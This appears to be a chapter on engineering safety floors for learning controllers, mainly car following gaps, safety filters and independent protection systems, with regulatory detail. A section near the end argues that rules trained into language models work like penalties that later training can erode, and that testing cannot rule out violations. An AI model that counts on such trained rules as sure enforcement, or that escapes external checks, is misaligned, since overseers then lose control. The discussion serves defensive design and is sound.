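For cars, the equivalent of the safety limit is a collision. The braking rule discussed earlier assumed no reaction delay and equally hard braking by both vehicles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) drop both assumptions in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by miles driven, partly because any software change would restart the count.

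The model gives the minimum distance as

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking that the rear car will apply after that.
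- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes the front car could apply.
- The bracket with a plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula adds the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts to the distance it then needs to stop, and subtracts the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and both cars brake at 8 m/s². The distance is

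$$13.89 + 0.38 + 53.57 - 48.23 = 19.61 \text{ metres}$$

which is a time gap of about 0.7 seconds. If the rear car brakes at only 6 m/s², the third term rises to 71.43 and the gap to about 1.35 seconds. The table shows other combinations at the same speed.

| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Response time (s) | Minimum distance (m) | Time gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
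| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 19.6 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 29.3 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 47.1 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 2.16 |

The result is so sensitive because it is the difference between two large stopping distances, and a modest change to either one is large compared with that difference. A designer could therefore justify almost any floor between 0.7 and 2 seconds with braking figures that look reasonable, so anyone reviewing a proposed floor should ask for those figures first.

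The two braking figures need different kinds of evidence. A manufacturer can measure its own car's brakes with worn tyres and a full load and use the worst result, but it cannot measure the brakes of whatever car is in front. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would be safe but would require a gap of 3.1 seconds at 100 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values, because doing so means deciding what drivers may assume about each other. Their proposal allows different values for wet or icy roads.

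The model also specifies how the rear car must respond when the distance falls below the minimum. It may not accelerate harder than $a$ during the response time, and after that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

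The derivation also assumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front one, which a designer could easily overlook. Take a car that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry that brakes at 6. The formula gives a minimum gap of 3.5 metres, but the car would hit the lorry from that distance. The lorry slows while the car is still reacting, and the car closes 6.2 metres before its speed falls to the lorry's. Someone who enters excellent brakes into the formula to justify a short gap may therefore get one that is too short even if the brakes perform as specified. The simplest protection is never to enter a $b_{\min}$ larger than $b_{\max}$.

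The minimum gap also depends on speed. With braking of 6 and 8 m/s² and a 0.5-second response, it is 1.08 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.52 seconds at 130 km/h. A single fixed gap would have to be 1.52 seconds at every speed, unless the car instead used a fixed rule to calculate the gap from its speed.

The formula has no allowance for sensor error, but the nuclear method can supply one. If the radar measures distance to within 0.5 metres and the front car's speed to within 0.5 metres per second, the speed error changes the calculated distance by about 1.7 metres at 100 km/h. Combining the two errors by root-sum-square gives an allowance of 1.8 metres, which raises the floor from 1.35 to 1.41 seconds. In this example, uncertainty about the brakes affects the floor about ten times as much as uncertainty about the radar.

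### What the rules for cars require

ISO 15622 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2018), the international standard for adaptive cruise control, does not let drivers select a gap shorter than 0.8 seconds in steady following. The system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at speeds above 8 metres per second (29 km/h). At 100 km/h, 0.8 seconds is 22 metres. With the other assumptions unchanged, that is enough only if the car can brake at 7.6 m/s² when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The standard covers systems that support a driver and have limited braking, so part of the protection comes from the driver's own braking. It would therefore be a mistake to use the same minimum for a car that drives itself.

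Standards have not always set the same minimum gap. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* (Bernsteiner, 2016) cites one standard with a minimum of 1 second and another with 0.8 seconds. It also fits a gap of 1.17 seconds to data from test drives, so neither minimum is far from the gap people keep when they drive themselves.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets longer minimum gaps for systems that take over the driving in a motorway lane. A separate regulation, No. 171, covers assistance that a driver supervises. The last column of the table gives the result of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula for a car, with braking of 6 and 8 m/s² and a 0.5-second response.

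| Speed (km/h) | UN minimum, cars and vans | UN minimum, buses and lorries | Formula, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) | 1.07 s (2.1 m) |
| 20 | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) | 0.97 s (5.4 m) |
| 40 | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) | 1.03 s (11.5 m) |
| 60 | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) | 1.13 s (18.8 m) |

From 10 km/h upwards, the UN's minimum following gap for cars increases by 0.1 seconds for every 10 km/h, and manufacturers interpolate between the listed speeds. The target gap may never be less than 2 metres while the car is moving. At 60 km/h, the gap would be long enough even for a car that could brake at only 4.7 m/s² behind another braking at 8 m/s², so the rule leaves some margin for poor tyres or a slower response.

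The table stops at 60 km/h because the original regulation did not allow these systems to go faster. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the amendments, shows that a new version raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the minimum distance required in the country where it is driving. A car that crosses a border may therefore need a different floor. The file that lists each country's distance is then part of the safety floor and needs the same protection from the learning controller.

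Keeping the national minimum gap may not be enough to comply with the regulation, which separately requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. A car that brakes poorly has to keep a longer gap than the legal minimum to meet this requirement. Its manufacturer should calculate both distances and use the longer one.

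### Missed and false interventions

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h with a floor of 1.35 seconds, and another car moving at the same speed cuts in 1.0 second ahead. Under the strict response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car would have to brake at 6 m/s² for about 0.3 seconds after reacting. Slowing gently at 1 m/s² would restore a safe distance in about 1.6 seconds, but the car might not stop in time if the other driver braked hard during that period. The strict response would jolt the passengers and could surprise the driver behind every time somebody merged. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, acknowledges that the required responses can be quite harsh when comfort and fuel also matter.

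Under the UN regulation, when a cut-in or a slowing vehicle ahead reduces the gap below the minimum, the system has to restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking, except in an emergency. ISO 15622 also lets the distance fall below the minimum temporarily. As in the earlier cruise control example, the minimum limits only the gap the system targets, and emergency braking needs its own threshold.

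For that threshold, the UN regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². If a car is closing at speed $v$ on another that keeps a constant speed, it needs to brake at $b$ when the time to collision is $v/(2b)$. The table uses a closing speed of 30 km/h and brakes that can reach 8 m/s².

| Braking that triggers an emergency (m/s²) | Time to collision at that point (s) | Time to spare before a collision is unavoidable (s) |
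|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 7 m/s² leaves almost no time for the brakes to build up pressure, so the car would hit things it could have avoided. With a threshold of 3 m/s², it would often brake hard behind a car that was about to change lanes. On a wet road where the brakes can reach only 5 m/s², a threshold of 5 m/s² leaves no time to spare.

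For cut-ins, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision when the time to collision is longer than $v/(2 \times 6) + 0.35$ seconds, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Here $v$ is the closing speed in m/s, 6 is the braking figure in m/s², and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds. The UN accepts that some collisions will happen when the time to collision is shorter than the threshold.

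Cost is another way to choose a threshold. If $p$ is the probability that a collision will happen without intervention, $C_M$ is the harm from a missed intervention and $C_F$ the harm from a false one, then intervening does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a needless emergency stop does a hundredth of the harm of a missed collision, the car should intervene whenever $p$ is above about 1%. About 99 of every 100 interventions at that threshold would be false. A high share of false interventions therefore doesn't prove that a limit is too strict. But it does wear down trust, and operators may start to bypass a function that keeps interrupting them.

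The consequences of an unnecessary intervention also differ between systems. A false reactor trip costs money and puts some stress on the plant, but it leaves the reactor shut down, which is usually the safer condition, so engineers can err strongly on the side of tripping. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision behind it. An insulin pump that refuses a dose protects against low blood sugar, but if the user needed the insulin, their blood sugar stays too high. For the car and the pump, a stricter limit can cause harm as well as prevent it, so the calculation has to include both.

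Adding instruments can reduce both kinds of error. If a plant trips when any two of three instruments signal a trip, one faulty instrument cannot cause or prevent a trip by itself. With a one-in-40 chance that each acts too late, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.2%, provided their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if the instruments come from the same manufacturer and were calibrated on the same day with the same test equipment. And when the pressure itself fluctuates, all three measure the same fluctuation, so voting does little to prevent false trips caused by running too close to the setpoint.

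The other common remedy is to wait for a second reading before acting. This filters out momentary errors but lengthens the response time, so the designer also has to raise the floor. In the example with braking of 6 and 8 m/s², waiting an extra 0.1 seconds raises the minimum gap at 100 km/h from 1.35 to 1.51 seconds, because the car travels farther before it brakes and may also have sped up.

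## Enforcing the limit outside the learning controller

A minimum gap protects people only if something in the car stops the learning controller from going below it. Designers can place the limit in the controller's objective, its optimiser, a filter on its output or a separate protection system. The table shows how each placement would handle a controller that has learned to target a 0.8-second gap when the floor is 1.0 seconds.

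| Placement | What happens | What can move or defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | The car follows at 0.8 seconds if the benefits outweigh the penalty | Any change to the other goals or their weights |
| Constraint inside the optimiser | The planner rejects every plan with a gap below 1.0 | Wrong predictions, no plan that fits, an update to the planner |
| Safety filter on the output | The planner may still request 0.8, but the filter changes the command | Bad sensor data, a wrong model of the car, too little braking power |
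| Separate protection system | A second sensor triggers the brakes through its own wiring, whatever the planner does | A fault that affects both systems, a hazard it does not measure, a bypass |

With each row down the table, the limit is further from the learning software, harder to change by accident, and more expensive to build.

### Limits inside the controller

A penalty is easy to add to the objective, but a change elsewhere in the objective can make it ineffective. Suppose the objective awards 1 point for every tenth of a second cut from the following gap and deducts 1.5 points for every tenth below a floor of 1.0 seconds. Following at 0.8 seconds then earns 2 points and loses 3, so the car stays at 1.0. If an update later doubles the value of traffic flow, the same gap earns 4 points and still loses 3, so the car drops below the floor even though the penalty hasn't changed.

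A constraint inside the optimiser excludes unsafe options instead of penalising them, so no choice of weights can shorten the gap below the limit. But the constraint applies to the predicted gap, which will be wrong if the car ahead brakes harder than expected. It also fails when no plan can satisfy it, such as just after another car cuts in 0.7 seconds ahead. The software then needs a substitute command that the constraint doesn't cover. The constraint is also usually in the same code as the rest of the planner, so one update can change both.

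Some reinforcement learning methods treat the constraint as a limit on average unsafe behaviour. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a limit still permits rare catastrophic failures. For example, a limit of 0.001 collisions per trip allows a policy that crashes once every thousand trips.

Google's data-centre cooling system applies safety constraints both inside and outside the optimiser. In the version that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2018, cloud software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It picks the settings that should use the least energy while meeting the data-centre operators' safety constraints. The control system at the site then checks those settings against its own constraints before applying them. An error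 in the cloud software should therefore not push the plant past a local limit, though the system could still apply settings that create a hazard neither set of constraints covers. The engineers also kept the optimiser within a narrower range than the plant could handle. This reduced the energy savings, but DeepMind still reported an average of about 30%.

### How safety filters work

A safety filter sits between the controller and the brakes, motors or valves. Cao and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that measures how close the system is to the limit, a fallback that supplies a safe command, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. The main designs differ in how the monitor detects unsafe commands.

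*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Before operation, an algorithm computes which actions to block in each situation, using a simplified model of the environment and the requirement written as a logical formula, such as "the gap never falls below one second". The shield doesn't depend on how the learning controller works inside, so developers can retrain the controller without rebuilding the shield.

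The method's main weakness is that somebody has to supply the model. The model can also become very large. A car-following shield with 20 bands of distance, 20 of closing speed and 5 possible actions has 2,000 combinations to check. Adding ten bands of the car's own speed and five of road grip raises that to 100,000.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the idea in small simulated worlds, including one where a software agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, the agent eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield that blocked actions above a set risk, 0.01 in one test and 0.001 in another, it scored well early and had only a few violations. A shield that tolerates some risk will allow some violations, so the risk threshold is part of the safety floor and needs the same protection as the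 rest of it.

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. The designer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then requires

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. For a minimum time gap $T$, take $h = d - Tv$, where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead and $v$ is the following car's speed. If the car ahead travels at $v_L$, the condition becomes a cap on acceleration:

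$$a \le \frac{(v_L - v) + \gamma h}{T}$$

The table uses a floor of 1.0 second, a following car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and $\gamma$ at 0.5 per second.

| Distance (m) | Speed of car ahead (m/s) | Margin $h$ (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 27 | 20 | 2 | −4 |
| 27 | 10 | 2 | −14 |

In the first row, the filter never changes the command, because a cruise control would not accelerate at 5 m/s². In the second, it would reduce a request for 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² and leave a request for 0.5 m/s² unchanged. In the third, it makes the car brake. A robot that can move in several directions has many safe commands, and the filter normally picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

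The condition strictly applies to continuous control, but a real filter recalculates at intervals, so the system can slip slightly past the limit between calculations. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that, for a simple model of motion, this overshoot approaches zero as the interval does. They describe intervals of 0.01 seconds or less as typical in simulation. A designer who runs the filter less often should add the overshoot to the floor, as with sensor error.

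A predictive safety filter looks further ahead than one step. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes such filters as solving a planning problem for every command that the controller proposes. For a car, the sequence would be:

1. Take the proposed command and predict the car's position and speed one step later.
2. Search for a series of further commands that would bring the car safely to a stop from there.
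3. If the search succeeds, send the proposed command and save the stopping plan.
4. If it fails, discard the proposal and carry out the next step of the plan saved earlier.

The filter never moves the car without a stopping plan, so it always has a fallback. The plan is reliable only if its predictions are correct. A plan that assumes the car ahead can brake at no more than 8 m/s² can fail if that car hits a wall and stops faster. The filter must also find a plan before the next command is due, which can be hard for a complicated machine on a small computer.

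The Simplex architecture is the simplest to check. It has two controllers: a complex one that performs well and that nobody has proved safe, and a plain one that engineers have verified. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if the predicted next state is safe} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

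where $u$ is the command sent to the machine. The safety argument then rests on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so developers can change the complex controller as often as they like. "Safe" here has to mean that the backup could still rescue the system. If a car's backup is to brake at 6 m/s², the switch at 100 km/h must happen by 37.5 metres under the braking assumptions used earlier. At 30 metres, the verified controller might run into the car ahead while working exactly as designed.

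*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents US fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, describes the same arrangement of monitor, switch and recovery function, which it calls run-time assurance. Developers can use this arrangement to fly software that they could not certify by conventional means, provided that these three parts meet the higher standard.

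### When no safe command exists

The last row of the barrier function table requires braking at 14 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. With brakes that reach 8 m/s², the car would still avoid a collision if the car ahead kept its speed. But the gap would shrink to about a metre less than the one-second distance before recovering, and no filter could prevent this shortfall.

*Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses the term "barrier authority" for the fastest rate at which a machine can increase $h$. In that last row, full braking gives −15 + 8, or −7 metres per second, so the margin shrinks whatever the filter does. Designers can avoid this by choosing a stricter $h$ that includes braking distances, as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula does. The filter then starts braking while the brakes can still keep the machine within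 the limit.

Engineers can also compute in advance a set of states from which some permitted command will always keep the system inside the set, as long as disturbances stay within an assumed range. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to commands from a person instead of a learning controller. At each step, its filter makes the smallest change to the person's input that keeps the system in the set. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the assistance reduced workload and increased trust without reducing people's sense of control. The safety guarantee also depends on a linear model of the machine.

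When another vehicle cuts in, it can put the car outside the safe set. An ordinary barrier function then brings the car back only gradually, with no deadline. Gadginmath and colleagues instead widen the permitted region to include the car's present position, then shrink it to the real limit by a chosen time. With steady shrinking, the shortest workable deadline is the shortfall divided by the lowest barrier authority along the way. If the car is 5 metres short and gentle braking can always add at least 2 metres per second to the margin, the deadline can be as short as 2.5 seconds. A designer can use this method to combine a hard limit with the smooth recovery that the UN regulation requires after a cut-in.

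### A supervisor that ran out of safe commands

The simulated car that learned its passenger's preferences is a useful test of these ideas because Mo and colleagues reported its safety supervisor's failures in detail. The car drove one-minute trips on a three-lane motorway among 18 other vehicles. After every eight trips, the software compared pairs of trips by the passenger's average emotion score and updated its weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness. For a passenger who cared only about speed, the weight on speed rose from one third to between 0.87 and 0.98.

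The fixed weight on collision risk was still only a penalty, so Mo and colleagues added a supervisor after the planner. It checked whether the planned path would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle within the next 1.5 seconds. If so, it tried a fixed list of simple commands and chose the safe one that changed the car's speed and heading least. If none was safe, it chose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest.

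Over 2,304 learning trips, the supervisor intervened on 1.621% of control steps, or about 9,000 times in 38 hours of driving. There were no collisions. But on 34 of those steps, the supervisor found no safe command and used the one that delayed the violation. This also happened on 15 steps in the separate evaluation trips.

The car also broke its motion limits, such as the cap on sideways acceleration, on 86 learning steps and 20 evaluation steps. The planner treated these limits as hard constraints, but its solver sometimes failed to find a plan, and the software then substituted a simple command to hold speed and steer straight. This accounted for 90 of the 106 breaches, and the supervisor's commands caused the other 16. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². A real car would have skidded, because ordinary tyres cannot deliver 11.7 m/s².

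Several features of the study prevent its clean collision record from being a guarantee:

- The supervisor looked only 1.5 seconds ahead, but a car at the top permitted speed of 25 metres per second needed more than 6 seconds to stop at its maximum braking of 4 m/s². A plan could pass the check and still lead to a position from which the car could not stop in time.
- The simulator gave the car the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. Those vehicles also followed the same driver model that the planner used to predict them, so its predictions were better than they would be on a road.
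- By the rule of three, 38 hours without a collision cannot exclude a rate of one every 13 hours.
- A variant that learned only about speed and motion sickness had one collision in its own 2,304 learning trips.

Mo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and say that the fallback and the supervisor must enforce the motion limits before anyone puts the system in a physical car. A designer reviewing any filter can list every route by which a command can reach the actuators, including those used only after a failure, and check that the limit covers each one.

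### Controllers that lean on their filter

A filter also changes what the controller learns. Suppose a filter caps acceleration at 1 m/s². Requests for 2, 3 and 5 m/s² all produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so training gives the controller no reason to prefer a safe request. Cao and colleagues note that when a filter only replaces the controller's command, the controller gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

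Yang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles and tested them on 1,000 new layouts. Some trained with a barrier function filter, some with an extra reward for proposing safe commands, and some with both. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
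|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with only the filter for protection was nearly perfect until the filter was switched off, and then did worse than one trained without any of the extra protection. This was probably because it had never experienced a collision and so had learned nothing about obstacles.

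Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, saw the same effect on a small four-wheeled robot. After training behind a filter, it drove to its goal from any starting point, but with the filter off it drove through the place where the obstacle was. They avoided this by mixing the filter's command with the robot's own and reducing the filter's share to zero during training. The robot first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle by itself. Penalising deviations from the filter's command, without letting the filter act, taught the robot neither skill. That conflicts with the 91.9% in the table, so how well a safety reward works seems to depend on the task and the reward's design.

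Yang and colleagues present training with both methods as a way to do without the filter, which is hard to run on a humanoid robot because of sensor noise and limited computing power. Their robot climbed real stairs and walked around obstacles without the filter. But in simulated tests, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That increase is a strong reason to keep the filter when the limit protects people from severe harm, even if the controller has learned to behave well without it.

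A controller can rely on a safety filter without losing performance if the filter stays on permanently. Oh and colleagues prove that a controller trained behind a suitable filter can eventually do as well as the best safe controller, provided that the same filter operates in use. The proof assumes that the filter never changes and is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest region where safety is still achievable. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps the same filter in training and use, so that robots playing competitive games learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

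The proof covers performance and assumes that the filter works. A controller that leans on its filter leaves the filter as the only protection, even if the design documents count two layers. A few measures help:

- Developers can penalise corrections during training, as in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which found that changes of this kind improved final performance and reduced chattering, the rapid switching back and forth between the controller and the filter.
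- They should train on the command that the machine actually carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that software will otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never happened.
- They can test the controller in simulation with the filter off. The result measures how much the whole system depends on the filter, and a fall from one release to the next is a warning even if nothing has gone wrong in use.

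Anyone who replaces or retunes the filter should also treat the controller as changed. A controller that has learned to operate at one filter's limits may send untested requests to the changed filter and trigger it far more often, and frequent triggering is itself a risk.

### Protection with its own sensors and actuators

A filter that reads the same radar as the planner will fail when the radar does. If the radar reports 40 metres when the true distance is 20, the planner will close the gap and the filter will approve the command. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a common-cause failure. The survey recommends that developers report which sensors a filter depends on, its longest delay, and how much control it has over the machine.

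A storage tank illustrates the value of independent protection. The control system fills the tank until a level sensor reads 80%. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading once every ten years and the control system keeps filling. A separate high-level switch that closes its own valve, and fails on one demand in a hundred, would reduce overflows to about one in a thousand years. Protection that relies on the stuck sensor would do nothing, so the tank would overflow once every ten years, however reliable the rest of the protection is.

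IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, treats separating control from safety as the normal arrangement. The basic process control system runs the plant, and a safety instrumented system shuts it down when a measurement reaches a preset limit. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, explains that the separation has to cover the sensors, the wiring, the computer that triggers the shutdown, and the valves or other equipment that carry it out. If both systems use the same valve and it jams, a separate safety computer cannot close it either.

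The guide gives several reasons for separation besides common failures. Separation makes the safety system easier to validate and to defend against cyberattack. It also lets plants change their control systems, which they do far more often than they change their safety systems, without disturbing the protection. This matters especially for a learning controller, because retraining may alter its behaviour every month. Retraining doesn't change a limit held in a separate system, but engineers still have to check whether the new version of the controller triggers the protection more often or in new ways.

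Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. In older plants, the two systems often had no connection and came from different suppliers. In others, a simple data link joins them. Integrated designs keep separate computers but share a network and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both. A few plants run control and safety functions in the same computer. According to The 61508 Association, combined designs can have advantages, but they may need substantial extra technical and organisational measures and make it harder to show that the functions are independent. One risk is that the same person designs, changes and maintains both systems. If an optimiser's developers can log in to the workstation that holds the setpoints, the limit depends on their access rights as much as on its separate hardware.

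Railways also separate driving from protection. Automatic train operation drives the train, while automatic train protection supervises its speed and how far it may go. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from EUG, a group of European railways, defines the driving system as not safety-critical and assigns its safety functions to other systems. The driving system may run only where ETCS, the European train protection system, guarantees safe movement. It must calculate the most energy-efficient speeds that keep to the timetable and stay within ETCS limits. An optimiser could therefore save energy by coasting earlier, but it could not raise the speed limit on a curve.

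The railway's existing protection may not justify saving money by building the driving software to the lowest safety grade. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) examined a design for future trains with more automation that specified this grade, called Basic Integrity, for the driving module. The analysis could not conclude that the grade was suitable, even after crediting the module with the existing protection, and warned that the design might have to change.

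Railways originally built that protection for trains with human drivers. Train protection fully covers overspeeding, but a driver in the cab also checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over when something breaks. A separate system protects only against the hazards it measures, so removing the driver can expose hazards that nobody had listed because the driver always dealt with them. Cars raise the same problem, since the 0.8-second gap relies partly on the driver braking.

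### Limits that exist only in training

Some limits have no external enforcement. Language models, which write text and increasingly operate other software, get many of their limits through training. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document called a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) says that the document mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says that its models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

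A firm rule in either document is written as a hard limit, but in the model it is a tendency produced by training and stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model has learned. Training alone adds no separate component that checks each answer against the rule and blocks violations, so the rule works more like a penalty in the objective than a filter. Later training for another purpose can weaken the rule's effect even if nobody edits the document.

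Testing cannot guarantee that a model will always follow a rule. If a model breaks a rule in none of 10,000 test conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its violation rate. That rate would still allow 300 violations a day across a million similar conversations. The bound also assumes that real conversations resemble the tests, which is doubtful when some users are trying to get a forbidden answer.

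Developers can put some limits outside the model. A model without the password to a payment system cannot send money through it, regardless of its training, and a payment service can refuse any transfer above a fixed amount. A separate classifier that screens answers before they reach the user is closer to a safety filter. But it is usually a learned model too, so it makes mistakes and has nothing like the braking formula to define what is unsafe.

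Many of the rules fail the earlier test because a system can't measure compliance with them in real time. No sensor can detect whether an answer is honest or what a person intends to do with chemistry advice, and training may be the best tool available for such rules. But a simple check can measure spending, file access and the dose a pump delivers. Anthropic says it puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That is also a good reason not to leave a measurable limit to training alone.

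## Limiting what users and personalization can change

A safety filter enforces the limit stored in it. If a dashboard menu can change that limit, a driver in a hurry can loosen it without any change to the planner, the filter or the brakes. Personalization software can also change the limit, and the driver may not notice because the software infers a preference instead of asking for one. For each setting, designers have to decide how far a user may move it and what the system does when the setting reaches the end of that range.

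The table shows four common arrangements, using the following gap as the example.

| Arrangement | How it works for the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The gap is fixed and appears in no menu | Drivers who dislike it switch the system off |
| Bounded range | The driver chooses anything from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds | Many drivers settle at the lower end |
| Warning | The driver can choose 0.8 seconds after dismissing a message | Drivers learn to dismiss the message |
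| Reset each session | The driver can choose 0.8 seconds, but the next trip starts at 1.5 | The driver may choose 0.8 on every trip |

A driver can still reach 0.8 seconds despite a warning or a reset, so neither creates a safety floor. Both work better inside a bounded range, where a mistake is less dangerous.

A reset suits choices made for a temporary reason. A driver stuck in snow may need to switch off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. US rules require it to come back on when the driver next starts the car. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 trips a year, wants a shorter following gap on one trip in 20 and never changes the setting back. If the car keeps the setting, the driver will make about 980 of those trips at the shorter gap, compared with 50 if it resets after each trip.

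Preferences that software infers should have a narrower permitted range than those the user chooses. A driver who brakes late several times may be tired, and software could wrongly infer a preference for short following gaps. One workable rule would let the learning controller set the gap anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds on its own, but require the driver to press a button for anything from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds.

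### Speed and following gap under one regulation

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The regulation is much stricter about speed settings than about the following gap.

The car must work out the speed limit for its lane and display it continuously. It assists up to a maximum speed set by either the detected limit or the driver. Drivers can choose a maximum above the detected limit, but the car must show at least a visual signal while it is speeding. Under paragraph 5.3.7.4.9, however, the system must not let drivers set a default offset, which would make the car exceed every limit by some amount.

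Suppose a driver sets the maximum to 99 km/h on a 90 km/h road, then enters a 70 zone. The regulation requires the maximum to drop automatically to 70, so the driver has to choose a new number to keep speeding. A default offset of 10% would have taken the car to 77 without any decision. The manufacturer may let the driver reject the drop before it happens, so this part of the rule prompts a fresh decision but doesn't block speeding. The system may also never assist above the highest speed limit in the country.

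Paragraph 5.3.7.5 requires the system to help the driver keep to national rules on the following gap. For a car or van, the manufacturer can meet this requirement by having the system either permanently display the gap setting or notify the driver, when it first comes on during a drive, that the setting is below 2 seconds. Neither option stops the driver from choosing a very short gap. Another paragraph requires the system to aim for appropriate distances from other road users but gives no number. By contrast, the UN regulation for cars that drive themselves sets minimum gaps.

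The size of the risk makes this difference hard to justify. At 100 km/h, a 10% speed offset lengthens the braking distance at 8 m/s² from 48 to 58 metres. Cutting the gap from 2 seconds to 1 reduces the distance between the cars from 56 to 28 metres, which is less than the 37.5 metres that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula required with moderate brakes. A likelier reason is that speed limits are legal numbers posted on signs, while many countries have no legal number for the gap. A manufacturer should therefore not treat the lack of a gap limit in the regulation as evidence that short gaps are safe, and can still use the ISO minimum of 0.8 seconds.

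The drafters disagreed about speed too. At a 2023 meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued for systems that enforce the detected speed limit. European Commission researchers presented evidence that roads with a wider spread of speeds have more crashes, and concluded that managing every vehicle's speed works better than managing a few. That evidence is the best argument against a hard speed cap on one type of car, because a single car at 50 among others at 60 widens the spread. The rule the drafters arrived at lets a driver deliberately keep up with traffic but doesn't let the car speed by default.

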